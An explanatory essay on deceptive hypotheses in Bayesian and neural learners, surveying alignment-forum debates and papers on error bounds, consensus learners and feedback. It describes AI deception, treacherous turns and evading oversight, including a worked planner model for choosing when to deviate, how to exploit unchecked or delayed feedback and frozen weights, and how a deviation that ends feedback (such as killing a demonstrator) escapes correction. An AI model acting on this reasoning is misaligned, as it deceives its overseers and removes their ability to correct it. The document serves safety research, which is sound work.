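Hubinger asked why deceptive hypotheses couldn't solve their coordination problem. Cohen replied that they have only one chance to act and no causal contact with each other. If two of them cooperate by spacing out their deviations, a third benefits just as much without contributing. The mixture contains such free riders because programs that behave this way can be written. Cooperators would have to help free riders as well as each other, which Cohen considered a bad move under any decision theory.

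Hubinger pointed out that programs that cooperate are equally possible, and thought they should eventually outcompete the free riders. Cohen answered that programs that cooperate only because somebody wrote them that way need extra code, and so start with less weight. To outcompete the free riders, they would also need a larger share of the benefits. He compared the cooperating programs to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen, only to lose it to others who eat it slightly early.

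This comparison fits hypotheses that deviate early to use up the learner's questions. Bayesian updating doesn't raise their weight for helping the others, and it removes them as soon as the human answers. But the hypotheses in Hubinger's group cooperate only by waiting until the learner no longer consults the truth. They lose no weight by waiting, and updating removes any free rider that deviates too soon, so the group can stay intact without rewarding its members.

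Another commenter suggested that deceptive hypotheses might help each other because their aims overlap. One might prefer that another take control, rather than have a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon. He argued that a typical deceptive hypothesis would find about as little value in a world run by another one as in a world run by humans.

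The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues uses only the hypotheses with the most posterior weight. It ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If all the weights are equal, it keeps 1/α hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's prior weight, which the designers must estimate.

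In the same comments, the researcher Koen Holtman worked out what happens if α is too high. In his example, 10¹⁰ candidate policies have equal prior weights and use the same accurate model of the world, but each tries to maximise a different reward. The human demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the agent if it misbehaves, so every policy does what the demonstrator expects. But all the policies also predict a moment when the demonstrator will be distracted and a single action could kill the demonstrator before they can react. Every policy except the true one chooses that action, because the demonstrator's death would leave it free to pursue its own reward.

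With α at 10⁻⁴, the learner consults 10⁴ of the 10¹⁰ policies. Nothing has yet distinguished the true policy from the others, so if the learner breaks ties at random, it has only a one in a million chance of consulting the true policy. It therefore almost certainly finds that the policies it consults all agree, and kills the demonstrator without asking. The policies don't need to coordinate, because the same action at the same moment serves all their aims.

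Afterwards, the policies recommend different actions and the learner starts querying the demonstrator again, but the demonstrator is dead and can only return an empty action. Updating on these empty actions eventually removes every policy that would take any other action, and the agent stops acting. Holtman remarked that the learner would still end up imitating its demonstrator if we took the true policy to be that of someone who had always intended to be killed.

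If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the learner keeps all 10¹⁰ policies, including the true one. At the critical moment the true policy disagrees with the others, so the learner asks one question, and the answer eliminates them. Cohen relied on this low cutoff in his answer to Hubinger, but it could also require almost 10¹⁰ questions if the deceptive policies deviated one at a time. A higher α reduces the number of questions only by excluding hypotheses, and the true one may be among them.

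Christiano raised two practical difficulties with consulting so many hypotheses. Efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the serious ones could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' prior weight to the true one's. He also asked whether it is safe for many systems to stop and ask at the same moment. A synchronised deviation makes each learner ask only one question, but many learners that contain the same hypotheses could all need human help at once.

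The neural networks in an ensemble could all make the same error without planning to, and a consensus learner would then act on that error without asking the demonstrator. One commenter doubted that such an ensemble would include anything close to the true demonstrator, and expected networks trained in similar ways to share some of their mistakes. Hubinger agreed that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and expected this to increase with size. Kosoy had suggested random starting points or added noise to make the population more varied. Cohen said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian learners.

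### Replacing simulations after they fail

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, suggested how simulators could maintain a group of deceptive hypotheses, an idea Wyeth discusses in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. For simplicity, Dai assumes that the simulators' universe and the learner's are both deterministic, never branch, and have the same laws of physics. The simulators run many copies of the learner's world and intervene in each copy at some point. If the learner's data show no intervention at that point, the copy no longer matches the data and its weight falls to zero. The simulators can then stop that copy and use its computing power to run a new one that matches everything the learner has seen so far and whose intervention is still to come.

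Christiano had considered a similar succession in 2021. One deceptive hypothesis might have more posterior weight than the true hypothesis after a billion observations, a different one after a trillion, and another after a quadrillion, with each dropping out of the posterior when it deviates.

Replacements add no new weight to the mixture. The hypothesis that the learner is in the thousandth replacement already had its prior weight before the first observation, because the prior covers every simulation that the simulators' universe will ever run. Each such hypothesis also has to specify which copy the data come from. Wyeth told a commenter that a civilisation running a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the weight of one that runs a single simulation. Picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

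Wyeth treats all the copies as one random hypothesis with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention. His counting argument, that moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare, then also covers the replacements. Suppose the copies together lead the truth by 20 bits, and those that intervene at a moment with a k-bit description have a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the copies' weight. Copies that intervene at a moment with a 15-bit description then start 5 bits ahead of the truth, while those that intervene at a moment with a 25-bit description start 5 bits behind it. Since the fractions can't add up to more than 1, there are at most about a million moments at which the intervening copies weigh at least as much as the truth.

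A consensus learner that keeps every hypothesis with at least as much weight as the truth might therefore need about a million questions. In a mixture, the copies whose intervention comes later still predict the same observations as the truth, so their weight lowers the probability that the mixture gives to an intervention at each moment. The sum of these probabilities over all the moments that pass without an intervention can't exceed 13.86, which is the 20-bit lead in nats. If a 10% chance of intervention is enough to change the learner's decision, the simulators can influence it at up to 131 pivotal moments, however often they replace their simulations.

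## When a deviation costs the hypothesis no weight

Deviations are capped only if, after each one, the learner sees the outcome, lowers the hypothesis's weight for predicting it badly, and has a better hypothesis to replace it. If all of this happens before the next forecast, the deceptive hypothesis in the running example, with its 20-bit lead, can make only six false forecasts at a confidence of 15/16 while its odds are even or better. If the learner never sees the outcomes, there is no limit on the number of false forecasts.

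### Decisions that never get feedback

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a review of Xu's essay on the Solomonoff prior that the problem must go away if a Solomonoff learner gets enough data before anyone asks it for an output. Nobody can compute how much data is enough, but in the long run the learner predicts as well as the best program in any world that a program could generate. A hypothesis that uses its predictions to influence people must sometimes predict worse than it could, so it falls behind. The agents inside it therefore end up with "zero degrees of freedom to use for influence".

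But a deceptive hypothesis that has agreed with the truth throughout training still has its full lead when people start using the learner. Wentworth's guarantee means that it can't keep deviating forever in ways that harm the learner, but it could still deviate six times after training ends.

Wentworth said his guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains another Solomonoff learner or reacts to the learner's own outputs, because a Solomonoff learner isn't computable. AIXI, an idealised agent that combines a Solomonoff predictor with a reward signal, is always in such a world, because its actions affect its future data. He therefore attributed the problem to particular environments rather than to the prior, and expected it to disappear once theorists had a good account of agents that reason about themselves as part of the world.

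A reply, apparently by Christiano, described a simpler way the problem could persist. If some important decisions never get feedback, and agents inside a hypothesis can recognise those decisions, the hypothesis can deviate only on them. The learner observes no outcome from these decisions, so the posterior odds don't change.

For example, the town might ask its learner for a rain forecast every day and for an annual estimate of whether each dam would survive an earthquake. The learner checks the rain forecasts against the weather, but it can't check the dam estimates unless there is an earthquake. A deceptive hypothesis could call a weak dam safe every year for decades, and its accurate rain forecasts would preserve its influence over the dam estimates.

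Occasional checks help if the hypothesis can't predict them. Suppose the learner makes each forecast first and then checks it with a probability of 10%. The deceptive hypothesis has at least even odds up to its sixth checked deviation, which is on average its 60th deviation. If the learner checks 1% of forecasts, it is on average the 600th. But if the hypothesis can predict which forecasts the learner will check, it can deviate on all the others without losing weight.

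Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant if every important decision got feedback and there was time to recover from a catastrophe. He also thought it unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, which designers would want to avoid anyway. Kosoy replied that the learner could reason about what the agents in the hypothesis would do without running them, which doesn't imply any waste.

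### Can prepared data replace later feedback?

Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought its timing didn't matter. He treated feedback as information about which decision is correct. If people can recognise the right decision in every class of problems that a deceptive hypothesis could single out, they can include examples of each class in the training data. The hypothesis then loses its influence before anyone relies on the learner, so he didn't consider catastrophes central to the problem.

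Christiano answered that people also have to find the relevant inputs. They can use adversarial training, which means searching in advance for inputs on which the system behaves badly and training on those. Or they can wait for the inputs to turn up in use and train on them afterwards, which works only if none of them leads to a catastrophe. If neither is possible, being able to judge every individual decision isn't enough, because the first bad one could be fatal. He thought it more realistic that many systems would encounter such inputs at the same time, in a first wave of failures.

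The two positions are closer than they look. Prepared examples quickly reduce a hypothesis's weight if it treats them like real decisions. At a loss of 4 bits per example, ten examples turn a 20-bit lead into a 20-bit deficit, without anyone acting on the false forecasts. But if the hypothesis can distinguish an example from a real decision, it can answer the example correctly and keep its lead. Wentworth's method therefore requires people to reproduce the conditions for a deviation convincingly, and they can't reproduce some conditions, such as Hubinger's factored RSA-2048.

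### Options the learner doesn't take

A learner that chooses between actions sees only the result of the one it takes. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the commenter who doubted the error bounds pointed out that a hypothesis with goals could make false predictions about options the learner is unlikely to choose.

Suppose the town can either release water from its reservoir or hold it, and holding it is safe. The deceptive hypothesis predicts with 15/16 confidence that holding the water would break the dam. The learner releases the water, never finds out what holding it would have done, and faces the same prediction the next day. The hypothesis can influence this decision every day without losing any weight.

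A false promise doesn't last as long as a false threat. If the hypothesis predicts that releasing the water will bring a great benefit, the learner releases it, no benefit appears, and the hypothesis loses weight. Wyeth noted in the same comments that threats may remain credible for longer than incentives, because the learner may never take the action that would test the threat.

The learner can test a threat by sometimes ignoring it. If the learner holds the water on a randomly chosen 1% of days, the hypothesis has at least even odds until the sixth test, which comes after 600 days on average. The designers may be reluctant to allow these tests, because holding the water would cause a disastrous dam break if the threat were true. Tests that would expose a false threat are harder to justify when the threatened outcome is worse.

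A small predicted chance of disaster is even harder to refute. Suppose the learner refuses any option with an estimated risk of 1% or more, and the deceptive hypothesis gives holding the water a 2% chance of breaking the dam. The hypothesis needs half the weight to keep the estimate at 1%. Each time the learner holds the water safely, the hypothesis loses only log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.03 bits, so its 20-bit lead lasts for about 686 tests. At one test every hundred days, those tests would take about 188 years.

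Cohen's assumption that each deceptive hypothesis is wrong once applies to imitation. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he contrasted imitation with reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses actions by the reward it expects from them and a hypothesis can be wrong repeatedly about actions the learner doesn't take. An imitator predicts what its demonstrator will do, so it can check every hypothesis by asking the demonstrator, without trying the alternatives itself.

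### Delayed feedback

Delayed feedback allows more deviations. Suppose the learner finds out the result of each forecast D rounds later, where D = 1 means just before the next forecast. A deceptive hypothesis can then deviate D times before the first error reduces its weight, which raises the cap by D − 1. In the running example, a delay of 100 rounds raises the cap from 6 deviations to 105.

A delay of 100 rounds lets the hypothesis deviate 100 times with complete certainty, compared with once under immediate feedback. The true hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight in each of those rounds, so the mixture loses about 20 bits each time. Its total loss is about 2,000 bits, whereas immediate feedback would limit the loss to about 20 bits.

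The harm the delay can do depends on when the important decisions occur. If 100 important rounds are spread evenly over 100,000, they are 1,000 rounds apart, and a delay of 100 rounds doesn't help the hypothesis. If they are consecutive, the hypothesis can spoil all 100.

Running many copies of a learner at once has the same effect as a delay. If 10,000 copies each make a forecast before any receives the results, they can all act on the same false forecast before the hypothesis loses any weight. Christiano's first wave of failures is an example. Updating on the results removes the hypothesis from every copy, but only after the failures have occurred.

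### Frozen weights, forgetting and restarts

If the designers freeze the weights after training, the results of the learner's forecasts no longer change them, even if the learner still sees those results. A deceptive hypothesis that leads by 20 bits at the end of training can then deviate in every later round. The same applies to a deceptive neural network whose parameters stay fixed while people use it. Retraining on a record of its errors restores the penalty, with a delay set by the time between training runs.

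Whether a hypothesis can avoid losing weight for its deviations depends on whether it can distinguish training from use. Suppose it can't, and must give a false action the same small probability in every round, in a world where the true action is certain. A higher probability would use up its lead in weight during training, while a lower one would rarely cause harm later. If use lasts as long as training, a learner that samples its actions from the mixture would take at most about 10 or 11 false actions on average, or about 105 if use lasts ten times as long.

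Some learners deliberately discard old evidence because the world changes and old data can mislead them, but this also discards the evidence of a hypothesis's old errors. If a learner bases its weights on only the last 1,000 rounds, each 4-bit loss disappears after 1,000 rounds. The deceptive hypothesis can then make about six deviations in every 1,000 rounds, or roughly 6,000 in a million, and still have at least even odds before each one.

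Restarting the learner has a similar effect if the new training data leave out the earlier deviations. The hypothesis starts again from its prior weight and regains its 20-bit lead once the wrong hypotheses have failed. Designers might remove records of bad forecasts to keep the learner from repeating them, but those records are a Bayesian learner's evidence against the hypothesis that caused them. Keeping each record together with the correct outcome preserves the penalty.

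### Training in synthetic worlds

Kosoy proposed a way to prevent a network from distinguishing training from use. The designers would train it entirely in synthetic environments, drawn from a broad prior that favours simple ones. It would learn how to predict in an unfamiliar environment and when to ask for help. If the real world is like another draw from the same prior, the network would have no evidence that training has ended.

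As a sketch of the reward for a forecast, she suggested

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (pᵢ + ε) ÷ (qᵢ + ε),

where pᵢ is the network's probability for outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. Asking for help earns 0. An exact forecast makes every ratio 1 and earns δ, which is slightly better than asking. If δ is 0.1, a forecast earns less than 0 once the largest ratio exceeds about 1.11, so the network should ask unless it expects to be more accurate than that. If ε is 0.01, giving 15/16 to an impossible outcome earns about −84. Designers can calculate this reward because they generated the environments and know the true probabilities. Kosoy said that this particular formula was probably not quite right.

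Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward might not pursue it. Kosoy replied that the designers could compare the network's results with the theoretical optimum and with the result of always asking. A network that did nearly as well as possible in the vast majority of synthetic environments would be unlikely to fail in a new one from the same source.

Hubinger then argued that a competitive system needs real data, and that text from the internet would reveal the year, how closely people were monitoring the system, and whether other systems had started to misbehave. He also expected later real-world training to swamp whatever the network had learned in synthetic environments. Kosoy answered that training on synthetic data could make up for deep learning's need for large amounts of data by teaching the network to learn efficiently from the few real observations it gets later.

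She also pointed out that Hubinger's objection is about realizability, so it applies to Cohen's Bayesian learner as well. Hubinger agreed that realizability was the problem under her definition, which treats the real environment as effectively a draw from the training prior, but he seriously questioned whether that assumption is practical. Her definition is more demanding than the one used in the cap, which requires only that the truth have some positive prior weight. A network could perform almost perfectly on average in training and still fail in a world that is very unlikely under the prior.

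### When no honest rival is ready

In a mixture, every observed error by the deceptive hypothesis transfers weight to its rivals, including the true hypothesis. Most neural networks instead learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one network's parameters to reduce its error on a small sample of data. Hubinger objected that Cohen's post had assumed away the whole problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, which selects among models. But he still thought most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

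Cohen agreed that neural networks lack the error bounds his method relies on, and saw this as a reason to look for learning algorithms that have them. He suggested that Gated Linear Networks, which are trained without backpropagation, might be a safer building block. He added that if perfect Bayesians were safe and neural networks were not, greater intelligence would seem to make the problem go away. Hubinger answered that the safety would come from a less efficient training process, not from more intelligent models. He thought developers would probably prefer a faster method to full Bayesian updating, however much computing power they had.

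Kosoy rejected the sharp division between the two. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, in that it needs only a reasonable amount of data relative to some sufficiently rich prior. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent must be approximately Bayesian at some level, but this doesn't mean it inherits the error bounds. He thought it was more like picking the single most probable hypothesis, and saw no easy way to get a list of the leading hypotheses from it. Kosoy suggested estimating a network's confidence from a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, in addition to training several networks from random starting points.

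If Hubinger's comparison is right, the much weaker linear cap applies instead of the logarithmic one for learners that follow a single hypothesis. Training several networks would help only if at least one of them were honest when the others deviated.

An honest hypothesis also needs enough weight, relative to the leader, for the learner to consult it. In the discussion beneath Xu's essay, Christiano said that methods based on comparing hypotheses stop working if the deceptive ones have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, which means the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy hoped to get it there with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does without a separate rule linking the world to the learner's inputs. A hypothesis would then have to describe only the laws of physics, and she didn't see what a deceptive one could explain about them that the true one couldn't.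 Christiano doubted that this change alone would be enough.

### Could training find an honest learner instead?

In the 2021 debate, Kosoy argued that any method powerful enough to find a deceptive predictor should also be able to find an honest one. Suppose evolution, run as a search for good predictors, produces a mind that predicts well in order to survive and then makes a false prediction at a critical moment. The mind knows this prediction is false, so an honest learner could use the mind's method of forming beliefs and ask for help when those beliefs leave the answer uncertain.

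Hubinger thought that the honest learner would be harder to find. A network's parameters might encode only an instruction to think up good strategies for some goal and carry them out. The knowledge needed for deception would then arise only when the network ran, so there would be no finished component to copy. Kosoy replied that the honest learner could produce that knowledge by running the same general reasoning with a different goal.

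Hubinger then compared two agents that plan identically but have different goals. The difference in their complexity is approximately

complexity of the intended goal − complexity of the deceptive agent's goal.

The deceptive agent can have almost any goal, because it behaves well in training as a means to that goal. The honest agent must have the intended goal, which may take many more bits to specify in full. If it takes 1,000 more, a prior that favours short descriptions gives the deceptive agent an advantage of about 1,000 bits, and the observed training behaviour doesn't reduce it.

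Kosoy answered that her reward for accurate forecasts is simple, and that a network in her scheme couldn't tell when to stop pretending. Her first point is persuasive for a system that only predicts, since "forecast accurately or ask" is a short goal. Hubinger's formula is more worrying for a system that must act on everything people care about, because a full description of those things could be very long. In either case, the formula concerns the length of descriptions, but gradient descent might find a long description more easily than a short one.

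### Error bounds for neural networks

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived a bound for neural networks that resembles the one for Solomonoff induction. The bound applies to a learner that sees an input, predicts a yes-or-no label, then sees the correct label and updates. The learner is fully Bayesian and averages over every possible setting of the network's parameters, starting from a uniform prior over a finite region of parameter space.

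No individual setting has positive weight under such a prior, so Bushnaq uses volumes. Take any reference network that predicts well. Let V be the volume of the whole region, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose log probabilities agree with the reference network's to within ε on every possible input. After n labels,

learner's total loss ≤ reference network's total loss + nε + log₂(V ÷ V(ε)).

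The proof uses the same step as the proof for an ordinary mixture, but replaces a single hypothesis's prior weight with V(ε) ÷ V, the share of the prior on settings close to the reference network. For example, if that share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for an ε of 0.001 bits, the learner's total loss over a million labels exceeds the reference network's by at most 2,000 bits, with 1,000 from ε (0.001 bits per label) and 1,000 from the prior share. A smaller ε reduces the first part but increases the second, because fewer settings agree that closely with the reference network.

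The bound holds even when later inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, as long as the learner keeps receiving labels and updating. For example, a network trained on outdoor photographs of animals could start to receive indoor ones. The bound also covers a deceptive network that behaves differently in deployment, under the same condition. The ratio of the volume of deceptive settings to the volume of honest ones replaces the prior odds, so a ratio of a million gives the deceptive group a 20-bit lead.

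The bound doesn't show whether such a ratio is realistic, and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate the volumes in practice. He also doubts that the prior of every kind of network resembles a prior over programs, since his definition of a neural network even includes a family of polynomials. He had expected a close match for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited memory and time, but proving this turned out to be harder than he thought.

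Real training is also not full Bayesian updating. Bushnaq's earlier post *Proof idea* described gradient descent as a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of it. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* disagreed, calling the two completely different learning algorithms for typical networks because gradient descent learns through local changes. The difference matters for the cap because a Bayesian learner can transfer its weight to an honest setting anywhere in the region, whereas gradient descent has to reach that setting by small steps from where it is.

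A close approximation to the ideal predictor can have a much weaker guarantee. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the ideal predictor's total expected squared error in an environment with prior weight w is on the order of log(1/w), but the bound for a learned approximation has an additional term, η/w. Such a term arises naturally if training limits only the average shortfall across environments. An environment with weight w counts for only a fraction w of that average, so its own shortfall can be as large as η/w when the average is η. If w is one in a million, the average shortfall must be below one in a million to keep the additional term below 1. The bound then grows linearly with 1/w, as it did for a learner that follows a single hypothesis.

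The guarantee also weakens if the learner has to predict parts of the data that follow no rule. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider sequences in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the others can be anything. They show that for some patterns, the sum of a Solomonoff learner's error probabilities on the fixed bits is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, so large errors can't continue forever, but its bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For fixed bits that a classification rule determines from the preceding data, they obtain a bound that grows only polynomially with program length, provided the program runs within a fixed time limit. Bushnaq's learner avoids this problem because it predicts the labels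 and takes the inputs as given.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a related bound on the complexity of a trained network. If a network predicts each item before training on it, the description length of its parameters is at most its excess loss on these predictions. A network that learns quickly therefore has a short description. But the description length is relative to the distribution of networks that the training algorithm tends to produce, so a deceptive network could also have a short description if the algorithm often produced deceptive networks.

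### Does training remove the disposition or only its visible cases?

When developers penalise a network for misbehaviour they saw, it may become honest, or it may learn an exception for those cases. Which of these happens could depend on the hypotheses' weights. Suppose a deceptive hypothesis leads the honest one by 20 bits and deviates when any of several triggers appears. The learner follows the most probable hypothesis, and each observed deviation eliminates the hypothesis that made it.

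After the first deviation, the learner may move to another deceptive hypothesis instead of the honest one. A variant that behaves well on the observed trigger but deviates on the others might take 8 more bits to describe. It has made no observed error, so it still leads the honest hypothesis by 12 bits and takes over. Once it deviates on a second trigger, a variant with two exceptions leads by only 4 bits. If that variant also deviates, the next one is 4 bits behind the honest hypothesis, which therefore takes over after three observed deviations.

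A general exception would change the result. Suppose it takes 15 bits to specify a rule to behave well whenever someone will check the outcome. A variant with this rule leads the honest hypothesis by 5 bits. This also puts it ahead of the variant with two separate exceptions, so the learner moves to it after the second deviation. No further penalty can reduce its lead, because it deviates only when nobody will check. The developers would see two failures followed by a perfect record, as they might if the network had become honest.

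The result would be different if the general exception took more than 20 bits, or if the learner checked outcomes in ways the hypothesis couldn't predict. For a network trained by gradient descent, the number of bits may matter less than how small a change in the parameters would produce each variant. An exception for one trigger could be a much smaller change than replacing the network's goal, and Hubinger's doubts about local search suggest that training might stop at the exception.

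The theory comes with little evidence from trained networks on this point. An experiment could test it by training a network to misbehave under several conditions, then penalising the misbehaviour under some of them and observing the network under the rest. Neither the debate between Hubinger and Kosoy nor Bushnaq's derivation in *From SLT to AIT* includes such an experiment or an estimate of how many bits an exception would take in a real network.

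## The treacherous turn as a choice of when to spend weight

The cap limits how often a deceptive hypothesis can mislead the learner, but it doesn't limit how much harm each false forecast does. If a few decisions matter far more than the rest, a hypothesis that deviates only on those can do more than half the harm of one that deviates every time. The treacherous turn then becomes an allocation problem, in which the hypothesis has enough weight for a handful of deviations and a planner inside it has to decide where to use them.

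### Choosing the rounds

Suppose a hypothesis has enough posterior weight for k deviations. Each round has a stake, which is the harm that follows if the learner acts on a false forecast in that round. Suppose also that harms add up, every deviation lowers the hypothesis's log weight by the same number of bits, and the planner knows the stakes in advance. The total harm is then the sum of the stakes in the k rounds the planner picks. Picking the k rounds with the highest stakes maximizes this sum, because swapping any picked round for one with a higher stake would increase it.

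Suppose there are a million decisions, of which ten have stakes of 1,000,000 and the rest have stakes of 1. In the running example, the 20-bit lead allows six deviations of 4 bits each. The average stake is about 11, so six errors on randomly chosen decisions cause an expected loss of about 66, compared with a loss of 6,000,000 if all six fall on high-stakes decisions.

| Lead (bits) | Deviations | Expected harm at random | Harm on the most important decisions |
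|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 6 | 66 | 6,000,000 |
| 36 | 10 | 110 | 10,000,000 |
| 100 | 26 | 286 | 10,000,016 |

A hypothesis that deviated on all million decisions would do about 11 million in harm. The cap of six errors prevents more than 99.999% of the expected harm from a hypothesis that errs at random, but only about 45% of the harm from one that errs on the highest-stakes decisions. Reducing the lead from 100 bits to 36 makes almost no difference to the harm from a hypothesis that picks its errors this way. If the stakes were spread evenly, at 11 per decision, any six errors would do 66 in harm.

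The planner doesn't need to recognise the important decisions very accurately. Suppose it can only narrow them down to a group of 100 that includes all ten, and it deviates on six of the 100 at random. The expected harm is about 600,000, which is a tenth of the harm possible with perfect recognition but still about 9,000 times the harm from errors spread over all million decisions.

### Deviate now or wait?

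A planner may learn each stake only when the round arrives, and it then has to compare the present opportunity with later ones. Let ℓ be the hypothesis's present log odds against the truth, and let V(ℓ, n) be the most harm it can expect to do in the next n rounds if it starts them with those odds. If the present round has stake s, and m is the probability that a false forecast would change the learner's decision, the planner does more harm by deviating now if

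m × s > V(ℓ, n) − V(ℓ − c, n),

where c is the cost of a deviation in bits. The left side is the expected harm from deviating now. The right side is the later harm that the hypothesis gives up by having c fewer bits for the remaining rounds.

For example, suppose each stake is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and every deviation succeeds until the hypothesis runs out of weight. The table gives the lowest stake worth a deviation.

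| Rounds still to come | One deviation left | Two deviations left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 78 | 63 |
| 10 | 86 | 77 |

If the planner has one deviation left and one round remains after this one, it should deviate now only if the present stake is above 50, the average stake in the last round. It should be more selective when more rounds remain and less selective when it has more deviations left.

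The odds also affect the left side of the rule. When the hypothesis leads by 20 bits, a learner that samples from the mixture acts on a 15/16 forecast about 94% of the time. At even odds it does so only 47% of the time, so the same stake is worth half as much to the planner.

Waiting doesn't increase the hypothesis's expected odds if the truth is in the mixture, so the only reason to wait is that a better opportunity may come. The operators could try to make waiting unattractive by retiring learners at random. In the example with a million decisions, suppose the planner has one deviation left and can't tell when an important decision will come. The next decision has an expected stake of 11, so the planner should use its deviation on a stake of 1 only if the chance of retirement before the next decision is above about 91%. Even a smaller chance of retirement would make this learner less likely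 to reach an important decision. But if the operators replace it with a learner with the same prior and training data, the new mixture will contain the same hypothesis with the same lead.

If the learner asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, m is zero for any drastic deviation while the truth is among those hypotheses. Cohen worked through the planner's options for this case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The planner first estimates whether the learner's cutoff is low enough to include an honest hypothesis. It can judge this from its data, because every observation there comes from a request for help. If the honest hypothesis is included now but will drop out later, the planner should wait. If it will never drop out, the planner can only make small shifts in probability or hope that the operators eventually raise the cutoff.

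### A deviation that ends feedback

Suppose the false rain forecast causes a flood that destroys the town's rain gauges, but the town keeps using the learner. The learner then observes no more outcomes, so the deceptive hypothesis keeps its 20-bit lead and can deviate in every later round. If the flood happens on the first of the million decisions, the hypothesis can cause all 11 million in harm.

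The error bounds still hold. The learner's total loss on the outcomes it observes is at most about 20 bits, and its record may contain no errors, because the record stops before the first one. The cap on checked deviations also holds, since no deviation was checked, but it doesn't prevent the harm, which happens in rounds the cap doesn't cover.

If a decision ends feedback, its stake also includes all the harm that becomes possible afterwards. A planner that follows the rule above would therefore rank such a decision near the top even if its immediate effects were minor. A decision can also be final without ending feedback. If the flood kills everyone in the town but the gauges survive, the learner will correctly take 4 bits from the hypothesis, but too late to help anyone.

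Much of the theory of imitation learning avoids this problem by assuming that the environment resets. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that this assumption conveniently limits the significance of any mistake, and considers a setting that never resets, even for training.

### Comparison with Bostrom's treacherous turn

In both the allocation model and Bostrom's account, a system behaves well until misbehaving serves its goals better, but the two differ in what the system waits for.

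| | Bostrom's AI | Deceptive hypothesis with regular feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It is strong enough that nobody can stop it | The present stake is worth more than saving the weight |
| Number of turns | One is enough | Several, up to the cap |
| What the turn reveals | Its real aims, too late for anyone to respond | A false forecast, which costs it weight |
| Resource | Strength, which can grow while it waits | Weight, which doesn't grow relative to the truth |
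| What good behaviour shows | Little, because a patient unfriendly AI would also behave well | That it hasn't yet deviated, with no change in its odds against the truth |

*Treacherous Turn*, a forum entry on Bostrom's idea, gives two thresholds an AI might have to cross: becoming able to take what it wants by force, or becoming able to resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. A deceptive hypothesis has no corresponding threshold while feedback continues, because each deviation reduces its weight, however late it comes. A deviation that ends feedback is the closest equivalent, because nothing the hypothesis does afterwards can reduce its weight.

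Bostrom also describes a pivot point beyond which making an AI smarter makes it more dangerous rather than safer. Something similar happens when a mixture receives more data. In the running example, the learner's forecasts keep improving while the deceptive hypothesis gains most of the posterior weight.

Good behaviour on important decisions is more informative in the allocation model than in Bostrom's. If the learner gets the first five of the ten important decisions right, it can't contain an influential hypothesis that was going to deviate on six of them, though it may still contain one that will deviate on the last five. Bostrom's AI would behave well on all ten if it were still too weak to win, so higher stakes wouldn't make its good behaviour more reassuring.

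The first deviation barely reduces the hypothesis's posterior weight, so the learner trusts it almost as much on the next important decision. People who look at the stakes of the decisions could learn much more from the errors than the learner does. If two errors fell at random among a million decisions, the chance that both would fall among the ten most important is about one in 11 billion. Two such errors would be a good reason to stop using the learner long before Bayes' rule had removed the hypothesis. However, important decisions may also be unusual and difficult, so honest errors could cluster there too.

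The model leaves out this human response and assumes that harms simply add up. An early deviation might give an ally control of the reservoir, which would raise the stakes of every later forecast. The model also assumes that the planner tries to do as much harm as possible. In practice, the planner's aims might conflict with ours on only some decisions, and it would then ignore an important decision if it had nothing to gain from it. Finally, Bostrom's AI can copy itself, acquire resources or resist its operators, while a hypothesis in the model can only make forecasts.

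### Trusting a prior for prediction and for decisions

Demski explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* why good predictions don't justify trust in the decisions based on them. Suppose we believe that a prior is nearly optimal for prediction, meaning that a learner using it will make few errors. Those errors would probably do little harm if they fell at random, but they could be catastrophic if an adversary chose them. To trust the prior for decisions, we therefore also need an assumption about how its errors relate to the stakes.

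He applies this to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. He argues that even with a good prior, the razor supports only the belief that one of the shortest hypotheses consistent with the data is correct, not that the very shortest one is correct or harmless. He suggests looking for the conditions under which a prior that is good for prediction is also safe for decisions, and for planning methods that don't rely entirely on the prior.

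*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* considers several measurable properties that might rule out a treacherous turn. One is generalization accuracy, meaning how often a system is right on new cases. A strong enough guarantee of this kind would be sufficient, because a treacherous turn is a kind of error on new cases. But a guarantee that errors are very rare still allows one at a critical moment, so Demski also proposes importance-weighted accuracy. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be

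1 − (total stakes of the decisions with errors ÷ total stakes of all decisions).

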